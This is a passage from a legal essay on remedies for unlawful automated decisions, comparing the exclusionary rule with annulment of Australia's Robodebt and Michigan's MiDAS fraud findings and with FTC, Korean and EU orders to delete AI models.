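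One objection to relying on damages is that they were available before *Mapp* and had not worked. *Exclusionary Rule* infers this from the surge in warrants and training after 1961, which would have been unnecessary if lawsuits had already disciplined the police. The objection is fair against the lawsuits of the 1950s but weaker against Slobogin's scheme, which no American state had when *Mapp* was decided. His plan would also make police departments pay in many cases where American officers have had a good-faith defence in federal civil rights suits since *Pierson v. Ray* (1967).

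Saul Levmore and William Stuntz defended exclusion in 1990 partly because it adds little administrative work, since the criminal court already has the officer, the defendant and the evidence in front of it. The judge also does not have to put a monetary value on a lost hour of privacy. If a legislature sets damages too low, police can treat them as a fee for searching whomever they like, and if it sets them too high, police may avoid lawful searches as well. A court would face the same difficulty in valuing a passer-by's interest in not having a police camera scan her face.

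Tonja Jacobi's *The Law and Economics of the Exclusionary Rule* (2011) argues that if police respond to incentives, as the rule assumes, the prospect of losing evidence may lead them to give up on convictions and harass people with searches that no criminal court will review. Her objection would apply much less to a damages scheme, because a person can sue over a search that found nothing.

### Searches that never reach a courtroom

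Excluding evidence can deter police only when they want to use it in a prosecution. In field research in Kansas, Michigan and Wisconsin in the 1950s, Wayne LaFave observed that the rule did not deter officers who had no intention of prosecuting. Gambling raids were a common example, because police could seize the dice, disrupt the game and let the charges collapse. Jerome Skolnick, who spent 15 months observing an American force in the 1960s, found that detectives took the rule more seriously in more important cases. Even when police do prosecute, a judge may never examine the search closely, because most convicted defendants plead guilty.

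This weakness also applies to any police force that uses AI to find or watch people. It is much less of a problem when a public agency uses AI to make formal decisions. A welfare agency that calculates debts automatically wants to collect the money, and a court that annuls a debt takes that money away even if nobody is prosecuted. The agency avoids this only if the people who receive its letters pay without objecting. A company that uses software to reject job applicants is even less likely to be challenged, because few applicants will know why they were rejected.

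### Who bears the loss

When a judge excludes evidence, the prosecutor loses the case, but the officer who found the evidence keeps his salary and usually his rank. Oaks considered this a basic limit of the exclusionary rule, which he thought could work only by influencing police in general. Orfield's interviews suggest that a department can overcome this limit by imposing consequences on officers when evidence is excluded, but the rule does not require departments to do so.

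Unlike the police, a company that breaks the rules when deploying AI loses revenue if a court voids the results, and it can pass that loss on to the managers responsible through pay and promotion. Public agencies are more like the police, because the official who wrote a thin assessment may have moved to another post by the time a court voids the results, and taxpayers cover the cost.

AI adds a further difficulty because the developer and the deployer are often different organisations. Lee (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that orders to destroy unlawfully trained models rest on the same principle as the exclusionary rule, that nobody should profit from their own wrong. In practice, she writes, such an order can burden innocent firms that depend on the model while having little effect on the wrongdoer. A deployer that skipped its assessment might lose only a software subscription,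 which it could replace within a week.

### Judges who do not want to free the guilty

A judge who rules on an unlawful search usually already knows that it found evidence. Excluding that evidence may release a person who is plainly guilty. Judges can avoid this by narrowing the exclusionary rule, as the Supreme Court did in *Leon* and *Herring*, or by believing an officer who says the search was lawful.

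In *Improbable Cause*, Wilson (2010) looked for the second response in 584 orders that federal judges in Kansas issued in 2008 and 2009. Defendants accused the police of dishonesty in 31 of them. In 14 cases with evidence on both sides, the judge believed the police every time. In nine others, the defendant had substantial evidence of a serious police error or lie. The judges believed the police in six of those, disbelieved them in two and decided the ninth on other grounds.

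Wilson acknowledges that the judges may have been right, since nobody outside the courtroom can be certain who was lying. But Orfield's second Chicago study, in 1992, had already concluded that judges sometimes ignored police lies to secure a conviction. The Cato Institute's *Broken Trust* similarly describes false police testimony as common and rarely punished, and attributes this partly to the close relationships between police, prosecutors and judges.

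This reluctance also distorts what officers learn from exclusion. Wilson describes a highway officer who stopped a car without lawful grounds, found cocaine, and then testified that the driver had veered out of his lane. Excluding the cocaine might teach such an officer to stop making unlawful searches, or to tell a more convincing story next time, especially if judges seldom question officers' accounts.

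Whether the same reluctance would protect AI deployers depends on who benefits from voiding. A judge who excludes a correct face match in a murder case faces the same choice that American judges have faced since *Weeks*. But a judge who annuls an automated welfare debt doesn't risk freeing a guilty person, and may be helping someone who never owed the money. Judges would be reluctant for a different reason if the order affected many people at once, for example by cancelling thousands of correct payments or shutting down software that hospitals were using.

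Courts would still have to decide whom to believe. Automatic logs make some lies harder, since an officer can more easily claim falsely that a suspect dropped a packet of heroin than fake a match score that the software recorded. But courts could not tell from a log whether the person who wrote "risk of bias: low" had any reason to think so.

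## Annulling decisions made by unlawful automated systems

An agency can easily annul a single automated decision by cancelling it and returning whatever the person paid. When the whole system is unlawful, the agency must also find every other decision that the same method produced, and its records may not be sorted by method. Australia had to do this when it cancelled hundreds of thousands of welfare debts, as did Michigan when it reversed tens of thousands of findings of benefit fraud.

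### How Robodebt produced debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to look for people who had earned more than they reported. The system took a person's pay over a longer period from tax records, divided it equally among the fortnights, and compared the result with the person's own reports. This method, called income averaging, is simple arithmetic and involves no machine learning.

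Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income in those 13 fortnights. The system averaged her pay over all 26 fortnights, so it counted A$500 of income in each one and treated part of her benefit as an overpayment.

The agency then asked her to confirm or correct the figures. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips from years earlier, it treated the average as her real income and demanded repayment. It could take the money from her tax refund or bank account. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

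### From one cancelled debt to hundreds of thousands

By May 2017, a tribunal that reviews government decisions had rejected the use of income averaging in about 29 rulings. The government did not appeal, but it continued to use the method. Each ruling applied to only one person's debt, so the agency could lose a case and keep collecting from everyone else.

Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court instead. Pro Bono Australia reports that the benefits agency, Centrelink, had been writing to her old address, and that she learned of her alleged debt when it took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, puts the debt at A$2,754 in its *Explainer* (2019). On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring its demand invalid because averaged tax data could not establish that she owed that amount. According to the orders, quoted in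 Information Age, the conclusion that she owed a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

The government had already dropped its claim against Amato, so according to Mondaq the court ordered it to pay only A$92.06 in interest and her legal fees. That was a small sum for a national agency, but the case mattered because the same reasoning applied to every other debt based on averaging alone, and because the law firm Gordon Legal had filed a class action eight days earlier.

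In May 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected on these debts, and in July it promised to cancel the unpaid ones. By early December it had refunded A$707.9 million. Officials had to inspect records by hand to check who was entitled to what, because the agency's systems did not separate debts based on averages from debts based on payslips. An accounting firm verified the results.

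The class action settled for another A$112 million, which mostly compensated people for the time they had been without their money. The court also declared the debts invalid. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, thought the declaration was worth having even after the refunds, because a government can withdraw a political promise.

### The legal advice

In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the Robodebt scheme was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Commission's findings at length.

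In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In a February 2015 document, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments and had proposed the scheme, told ministers that the law would need to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed it. Within two weeks, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that left out averaging, said that no new legislation was necessary, and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Commission found that Morrison knew the scheme still relied on averaging and "chose not to inquire" why the warning had been removed.

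Human Services sought legal advice three times in 2015 but, SBS reports, never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful. According to Lawyers Weekly, the Commission criticised Social Services for not passing on advice it received from the law firm Clayton Utz in August 2018. The Solicitor-General advised Human Services in September 2019 that debts based solely on averaging had no legal basis, but the department waited six weeks to tell Social Services.

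Officials therefore had a reasonably honest legal assessment of Robodebt before it began, but they kept its conclusion from the cabinet. This is some evidence against the theory that the threat of voiding encourages honesty. The officials risked having every debt the scheme raised voided, but they had more immediate reasons to please a minister who wanted savings. They may also never have imagined that the government would have to cancel debts on this scale.

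The new evidence led to a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for the victims. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or apply for more by proving their losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to a relative's death, a harm that no refund could reverse.

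### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. The system compared claims with other records and could find a person guilty of fraud without human review. The agency then added penalties and interest and seized wages or tax refunds. The agency sent many notices only to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended.

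The agency stopped these automatic decisions in August 2015 and began to review them. Associated Press (2017) reported that officials had overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 cases they had examined, an error rate of 93%. The full review, described in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 decisions made by computer alone. It also reversed 44% of the cases that the system had flagged but referred to an investigator, so human involvement had reduced the errors, but many remained.

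In most of the cases where the fraud finding was reversed, the agency concluded that it had overpaid the person but that the person had not meant to cheat. Reviewers therefore had to judge the fraud finding separately from the overpayment.

Refunds came to more than $20.8 million, much less than the balance of the fund that held the agency's penalties and interest. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016. Some of that money came from people who really had committed fraud. The legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget.

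Grant Bauserman's case shows that returning seized money may repair little of the harm. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He objected, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June. In September 2015, three weeks after he sued, it declared its decisions "null and void" and later returned the money. Bauserman continued the suit, seeking damages because the agency had taken his property without a fair hearing. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that he could seek damages because no other adequate remedy existed for that violation.

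The state settled for $20 million. About 3,200 people were to share it (Bridge Michigan, 2024), although the agency had put the number wrongly accused at about 40,000 (Michigan Public, 2023). Many of the accused had never lost any money, and others had sued or complained too late. The court had ruled in 2019 that the six-month time limit ran from the first seizure, which excluded one of the three original plaintiffs.

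### Who paid, and when

Refunds and settlements for Robodebt come to about A$1.4 billion. The AI Act, by comparison, caps the fine for breaching a deployer's main duties at €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company, and lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and both settlements, so much of it is probably money the government had no right to demand.

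Annulment is this expensive only when it covers everyone affected. The refunds only returned Australia's government to where it had started, and it had free use of A$751 million in the meantime. Only the settlements left it worse off than if it had never run the scheme.

Taxpayers bore these costs. In Michigan, the legislature set aside the $20 million, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). In Australia, the misfeasance claim concerned five senior officials, but the government pays because it is liable for what its employees do at work.

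The payments also came late. Lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, the refunds began in 2020, and the court expects the last compensation payments by July 2028. Morrison was prime minister by the time the government conceded Amato's case. Michigan's claimants waited more than eight years for their settlement.

### When the decision was correct

Robodebt's method was bad enough that few people would defend its results. The case is harder when a welfare agency's system uses real fortnightly payslips and correctly calculates that a man was overpaid €2,000, but the agency never carried out the fundamental rights assessment required by Article 27 of the AI Act. The article does not specify whether such a decision is valid, so national courts would have to decide.

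The main argument for annulling the debt is that the duty to assess would otherwise have no effect on the agency's results. The agency would lose its wrong decisions, which it should lose anyway, and keep all the others. An assessment also covers problems that a correct calculation cannot reveal. A system might get every debt right while investigating mostly immigrants, and the man could not tell this from his letter.

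However, annulment would let the man keep €2,000 that other people in his position had to repay. It could also hurt people who relied on the system. If the same software had approved housing benefit for thousands of families, cancelling its decisions would leave them having to repay money they had already spent on rent. A court could avoid this by annulling only decisions that went against the recipient, but the man would still keep the €2,000.

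The Robodebt litigation suggests a way to deal with the windfall. The government argued that it could keep money it had collected unlawfully if the person really owed it. Murphy thought this defence weak because the government could still calculate the debt properly and demand it again, which would give the person a fair chance to dispute it. On this approach, annulment cancels the decision but not the debt. The man keeps the €2,000 only until the agency makes a new decision, unless the time limit for making one has expired.

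Murphy was less sympathetic to an argument that resembles the American rule on derivative evidence. Some people had sent in payslips after receiving a Robodebt letter, and their lawyers said the unlawful letter tainted the correct debt that the agency then calculated from them. Murphy expected this argument to fail at trial. He saw force in the government's argument that the legislation let it replace an invalid decision with a valid one, and he did not think the standard letter was coercive. He also thought that even a win would have been worth little, because the agency had the power to demand the payslips anyway. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action therefore received nothing from the 2021 settlement. Murphy was judging whether the settlement was fair, so neither view is a binding ruling.

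The 2026 settlement is slightly more generous. Someone who first received an unlawful demand but turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid can claim A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them, though they still owe the debt.

A missing assessment is harder to correct than a bad calculation. If the agency runs the same system again, it will get the same €2,000 and will still have broken the law, so it would have to complete the assessment first. This gives it some reason to comply, though not much if it can write a quick assessment after being caught and then reissue every debt.

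### Harmless error

Courts often refuse to annul a decision over a procedural mistake that made no difference to the outcome. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a person challenging a federal agency's decision must normally show that the error was harmful. In England, since 2015, the High Court must refuse a remedy if the outcome for the claimant would very probably have been much the same without the mistake, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. Under either rule, a court would probably uphold the €2,000 debt.

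Courts have sometimes been stricter about environmental assessments, which developers and planners must complete before major building projects. In *Berkeley v Secretary of State for the Environment* (2000), the House of Lords quashed permission to redevelop Fulham's football ground because nobody had carried out the required assessment. Lord Hoffmann said a court could not excuse the omission just because the result would have been the same. The UK Supreme Court was more lenient in *Champion* (2015), letting a planning permission stand despite a flawed procedure because the claimant had not suffered substantial prejudice.

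The EU's Court of Justice took a middle position in *Gemeinde Altrip* (2013), another environmental case. A national court may disregard a defect in the assessment if it is satisfied that the decision would have been the same without it, but it may not require the challenger to prove that the defect changed the decision.

The burden of proving whether the breach affected the decision could determine the outcome of most AI cases. A welfare claimant cannot test the agency's software, so a rule like the one in *Sanders* would protect even an agency that had never tested it. If courts applied *Altrip* to AI assessments, the lack of evidence would count against the agency. The agency might still keep the €2,000 debt in force by showing that a clerk with the same payslips would have reached the same figure. This would be much harder to show for a decision based on a statistical prediction, such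 as a fraud-risk score, unless the agency had kept test results from before the system went into use.

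## Ordering the deletion of models

A model deletion order requires the owner to destroy a trained model, so the owner also loses any future earnings from it. When a court annuls an automated debt, by contrast, the agency keeps the software that calculated it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first used model deletion as a remedy in 2019. By early 2025, the FTC had included the remedy in at least nine further settlements, according to Lee.

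The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. Explaining the remedy, FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter wrote that a company that collects data illegally should not be able to profit from the data or from any algorithm it developed with them (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024).

### From Cambridge Analytica to Ring

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that collected the profiles of more than 50 million Facebook users through an app. Users were told that the app would not collect identifiable information, but it recorded their Facebook IDs. The company reportedly used the profiles to predict voters' personalities for election campaigns.

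Under the FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019, Cambridge Analytica had to destroy the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that originated from them "in whole or in part". It had 10 days to do this and 30 days to confirm it in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone it had shared the data with. Earlier settlements with the FTC required Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app, to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

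Cambridge Analytica did not oppose the order. It had shut down in 2018, more than a year before the FTC filed its complaint, so the case is poor evidence of how a working business would respond.

The second order, in 2021, concerned Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 the company added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and switched it on by default. Its website later implied that the company used facial recognition only for people who had turned the feature on, but most users could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum meanwhile used customers' photos to develop its own facial recognition technology.

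The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" its users' biometric information. During that time, the company could ask users for permission to keep their face embeddings, the numbers that represent their faces. The order had no similar exception for models, so Everalbum had to destroy them even if users later consented. The app had already closed, as Bloomberg Law's *Photo App Settles With FTC Over Data Used for Face Recognition* (2021) reported, but the company was still doing business as Paravision.

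In 2022 the FTC used almost the same wording against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. They ran a weight-management app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that they had violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to delete the data of any child whose parents did not consent afterward. They also had to destroy any models or algorithms developed with children's data. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, mentioned the destruction of algorithms alongside the penalty in the Department of Justice's announcement.

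Kurbo may not have had any models to destroy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) pointed out that the FTC had not accused Kurbo of training an algorithm on the data, and that the settlement identified no affected model. If Kurbo had never built one, this part of the order had no effect on it.

The FTC announced two more settlements within days of each other in May 2023:

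- Edmodo, an online education platform, had allegedly collected children's data without their parents' consent. It had to destroy those data and any models developed with them.
- Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had allegedly let hundreds of employees and contractors watch customers' videos, including footage from bedrooms and bathrooms. It had to destroy recordings and face embeddings from before March 2018, along with any models or algorithms derived from the material.

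In a separate settlement over its Alexa voice assistant, Amazon had to delete children's data, location data and voice recordings.

By then, people who had worked on AI at the FTC regarded deletion as a stronger threat than a fine. In CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*, Meredith Whittaker, a former adviser to the agency, argued that large technology companies barely notice fines, whereas "the data and the models are where the money is". Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, expected the remedy to make companies keep better records. He said a company that cannot show which data went into which model risks having to delete more models.

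Winters's argument gives developers a reason to document their training data. It gives them much less reason to test a finished model for accuracy, because a company can know where its photographs came from without knowing how often its software confuses two faces.

### Rite Aid

The FTC case closest to a missing pre-deployment assessment is the one against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Its watchlist included at least tens of thousands of people. When the software matched a customer to the list, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Rite Aid instructed employees to approach most people on the list, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

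In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid had never tested the software's accuracy before using it. The company did not ask its first supplier whether anyone else had tested the software, and signed a contract in which the supplier refused to guarantee its accuracy. Rite Aid then ran a pilot in a few stores without measuring how often the matches were wrong. When it changed suppliers, it again obtained no test results. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

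The software produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, one entry on the watchlist triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another store, employees called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Low-confidence matches, which were more likely to be wrong, were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

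Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) had four main consequences for its use of facial recognition:

1. Rite Aid could not use the technology in its shops or on its retail websites for five years.
2. Within 45 days, it had to destroy all customer photos and videos that it had used or collected in operating the system, and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom".
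3. Within 60 days, it had to identify the outside companies that had received this material, instruct them to delete it and ask for written confirmation.
4. Before using any biometric surveillance system that the ban did not cover, it had to assess the risks in writing and test the system.

The second requirement differed from the earlier orders because the FTC had not directly alleged that Rite Aid collected the images illegally. Its complaint was about how the company used facial recognition. The FTC nevertheless treated the images gathered during that use, and any model trained on them, as tainted.

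The order did not require anyone to destroy the model that had produced the false matches. Both suppliers could keep their software unless they had used Rite Aid's images to develop it. Even then, Lee notes, it is unclear what would happen if a supplier refused to delete a model, since the suppliers were not parties to the settlement. Rite Aid also did not have to contact government bodies, so a police force that had received a customer's picture would not hear from the company.

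Fourth, Rite Aid must assess a system in detail before deploying it. It must test the system under conditions that closely match its actual use, measure its error rate and look for differences between demographic groups. It may not deploy the system without reliable scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate. The test results that Essex Police borrowed would not have met this standard.

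However, Rite Aid came under this duty only after the FTC had caught it. The company had stopped using facial recognition by 2020 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before the settlement. The FTC announced no fine. The deletion therefore removed the records and any derived models that Rite Aid still had, but the company had already used the system for eight years.

### Data-based and use-based deletion

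Lee argues that regulators and litigants use one name for two remedies. Data-based deletion applies when a model's training data was obtained unlawfully, even if the model works well and harms nobody. Use-based deletion applies when a model's use causes harm, even if the developer collected all the training data lawfully.

Data-based deletion rests on disgorgement, which takes from a wrongdoer whatever the wrong produced. Lee gives the example of an embezzler who steals $100,000 from an employer and uses the money to buy property now worth $150,000. The employer may be entitled to the whole property, even though it lost only $100,000. Similarly, a developer that trains a model on stolen photographs should lose the model as well as the photographs. The remedy depends on tracing, because a regulator has to show that the model came from those photographs.

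Use-based deletion is closer to a product recall. A manufacturer may have to recall a car with faulty brakes even if it did nothing wrong, because the aim is to prevent accidents. Lee describes a range of recalls, from a warning label or a minor repair to a halt in production with refunds for buyers, according to Margot Kaminski's review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. Deletion has no such range unless unlearning works well enough to remove only the fault, as a carmaker can replace only the brakes.

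Some claims for deletion concern both how a model was trained and how it is used. A mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide asked for deletion, alleging that the company had trained its models on data it took from him unlawfully and that the chatbot was dangerous to use.

Rite Aid's violation lay in how it used its system, but the FTC chose which models had to be deleted based on whose images had gone into them. Lee therefore classes the order as data-based in form, although the reason for it was use-based. The FTC's next three deletion orders, all in 2024, followed allegations of unlawful data collection by the security software firm Avast, the online mental health service Cerebral and the location data broker X-Mode.

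This is a problem for using deletion to enforce a duty to assess. Skipping an assessment is a fault in how an organisation deploys a model, and does not make the training data unlawful. Only use-based deletion clearly fits that violation, and none of the FTC orders that Lee examined was fully use-based. If a regulator applied the Rite Aid order to the imaginary police force that copied its assessment, the force would have to delete its recordings, its watchlist images and anything derived from them. Its supplier's software would remain unless the supplier had trained it on the force's images.

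### The FTC's legal authority

The name "algorithmic disgorgement" created a legal risk for the FTC in 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The Court held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek injunctions in federal court, does not let it recover a company's past profits. If deleting a model is a form of disgorgement, a company could argue that *AMG* also prevents the FTC from obtaining deletion under Section 13(b). The FTC filed its complaint against Rite Aid under that section.

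As Kaminski explains in Jotwell, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that the FTC can still obtain a deletion order as an injunction because deletion is not disgorgement. Disgorgement makes a company hand over money it has already earned, while a deletion order takes no money and governs what the company may do from now on. He therefore prefers the term "model deletion".

The argument is strongest when a model would go on causing harm, for instance by disclosing personal information from its training data. Deleting it then serves the same purpose as any other injunction. The argument is weaker if the model is harmless and the FTC wants it deleted only because the company should not profit from illegal data. Slaughter gave that reason, and a company could quote it as evidence that the order is aimed at a past gain. The company could also argue that the remedy is excessive.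 *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) suggests that deletion would often be disproportionate, and gives the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI as an example.

The FTC's deletion orders up to early 2025 all came from uncontested cases, so none of them tested these arguments. Cambridge Analytica was defunct and did not respond, and the other companies all settled. Slaughter based the FTC's authority on its general power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", but some commentators have doubted that this power would be enough against a company that contested the order. In 2022 the FTC sought comment on writing the remedy into a regulation. Its notice described the remedy as covering unlawful uses of automated systems, which goes beyond unlawful data collection.

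The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It could fine WW because the children's privacy law allows fines, but a company that deceives adults about their data may face only an order to change its practices. Kaminski suggests that Slaughter and Rohit Chopra, another commissioner, may have promoted deletion to replace the financial remedies that the agency was losing. This could explain why the FTC used deletion more often after the Supreme Court decided *AMG*, but not where the idea came from, because the Cambridge Analytica order and the Everalbum settlement came earlier.

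Other plaintiffs can seek deletion without the FTC's powers. Federal copyright law lets courts order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies, and several authors and artists suing AI developers have asked for models to be destroyed. Texas sued Meta in 2022 for running face recognition on photographs without consent, and asked the court to make Meta destroy "any neural network or algorithm trained or improved" with the data. Their settlement did not include deletion.

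### Alipay's scoring model

South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), ordered a model deleted in January 2025. The case involved Kakao Pay, a Korean mobile payment service that customers can use in Apple's App Store. Apple hired Alipay, a Chinese payment company, to connect the two systems and calculate a "non-sufficient funds" score for each Kakao Pay user. The score indicated whether the user was likely to have enough money for their purchases.

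According to the PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay sent Alipay its users' data three times between April and July 2018 so that Alipay could build the scoring model. The data included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and the number of payments and transfers each person had made in the past week. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data daily for Alipay to calculate the scores and update the model. The data covered about 40 million people, many of whom used Android phones and had no reason to expect that Apple's contractor would receive their details.

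The regulator treated the three companies differently:

| Company | Violation | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao Pay | Sent users' data abroad without valid consent | Penalty of 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million), with orders to correct its practices and publish the decision |
| Apple | Did not tell users that Alipay was processing their data abroad | Penalties of about 2.4 billion won (about $1.7 million), with an order to correct its privacy policy |
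| Alipay | Built and ran the model with data that Kakao Pay had provided without consent | Order to destroy the model |

The PIPC said that destroying the model would address the root cause of the violations. The order is a clear case of data-based deletion, because the regulator did not claim that the scores were inaccurate or that anyone had misused them. Writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min called the order a precedent because it eliminated "the very asset an AI developer hopes to monetize".

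Alipay's loss is harder to estimate. Kakao Pay was the only Korean payment service whose users Alipay scored for Apple. It had stopped sending data eight months before the order, so Alipay could no longer score those customers. The model might still have helped Alipay build a similar one for another country, but the PIPC did not estimate the model's value. Alipay received no fine.

Kakao Pay challenged the sanctions against it in court and lost on 11 June 2026. Sung (2026) reports in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* that the Seoul Administrative Court found the users' consent too narrow. Users had agreed to let Kakao Pay use their information for identity checks and payments, but they had not specifically agreed to its transfer to Alipay or its use in the scores. The court also noted that Kakao Pay had transferred data about customers who did not use Apple's services.

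The ruling supports the factual basis of the deletion order, because Alipay trained the model on the same data. But the court was reviewing the sanctions against Kakao Pay, so it did not decide whether the regulator could make another company destroy a model. Neither the PIPC's announcement nor Sung's report mentions whether Alipay has complied.

### European powers

In the EU, a regulator could order a model's deletion under data protection law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, published *Opinion 28/2024* in December 2024. The board stated that if a developer has processed personal data unlawfully while building a model, an authority may be able to order the erasure of "the AI model itself", depending on the circumstances. The opinion is guidance for national authorities and does not require any company to delete anything.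 Min wrote in 2025 that European authorities had so far concentrated on the underlying data.

Like most of the FTC's orders, this power is about how a developer made the model, so it offers little basis for destroying a properly trained model that a police force has deployed carelessly.

The AI Act is more promising for use-based remedies. It lets authorities require that a noncompliant system be withdrawn or recalled, regardless of how the developer obtained the training data. In 2022, some commentators read these powers in the draft Act as allowing regulators to order models destroyed. Lee notes that the final Act kept both terms, "withdrawal" and "recall".

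The provider of a recalled system keeps the trained model, so that reading is too broad. An authority might refuse to let the system return until the provider had retrained the model, which could make the old version worthless in practice. But that would depend on the fault. If the only fault was a deployer's copied assessment, a new assessment would fix it without changing the model.

### OkCupid, Clarifai and the FTC in 2026

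On 30 March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, over photographs that OkCupid had given away in 2014. That year Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the facial recognition company Clarifai, realised that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data" and asked for access. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The site handed over nearly three million users' photos, with location and demographic data, and set no limits on their use. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this, and the company did not tell the users.

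The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the settlement prohibits the two companies from misrepresenting their data practices for 20 years. They paid no fine because the FTC had no power to impose one for this kind of violation. Unlike many earlier privacy settlements, this one did not require them to set up a compliance programme or notify anyone.

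Clarifai deleted the photos after the settlement, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. It certified the deletion to the agency on 7 April. Nine days later, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with anyone else. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but criticised the FTC for settling on weak terms.

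The outcome resembles data-based deletion, but it came far too late to remove much of what Clarifai had gained. Facial recognition has improved so much since 2014 that a model from that period would probably have had little commercial value by 2026. Clarifai did not disclose how long it had used the models. Before the deletion, it had won contracts with the US military and investment from the chipmaker Nvidia, and nobody has established how much the OkCupid photos contributed to either.

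On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that orders to delete data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took the remark as a sign that the agency might abandon such orders. One commissioner's comment does not settle the FTC's policy, and the remedy has not always divided Republicans and Democrats. The FTC introduced it under a Republican chairman, Joseph Simons, and the commissioners voted 5–0 to refer the Kurbo case for prosecution (FTC, 2022). Still, Meador's remark contrasts with that of a senior FTC official who in 2023 called model deletion a "significant part" of the agency's approach to AI. A company that trains a model on doubtful data now has less reason to expect a deletion order.

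## How far an order reaches beyond the violation

Clarifai deleted its models without anyone working out how much the OkCupid photos had contributed to them. Lawyers use the term tracing for establishing which gains, evidence or models came from a violation. Disgorgement and the exclusionary rule both depend on tracing because they aim to leave the wrongdoer no better off than before the violation. A court that takes less than the gain leaves a reason to break the law, and anything it takes beyond the gain is a punishment that needs a separate justification.

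Tracing requires a comparison with what would have happened without the violation, but Lee points out that the law does not accept every such comparison. In her example, an embezzler who bought property with stolen money may say he had enough savings to buy it anyway. The *Restatement of Restitution*, an influential summary of American law, rejects that excuse. Similarly, police who searched a house without a warrant cannot argue that a judge would have granted one, though they can argue that they would have found the same evidence by another lawful route.

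The warrant example is relevant when an assessment is missing. A police force that copied its assessment form would want to argue that an honest assessment would have come out in its favour, so the face match would have existed anyway. If a court accepted this, deployers could skip every assessment they expected to pass.

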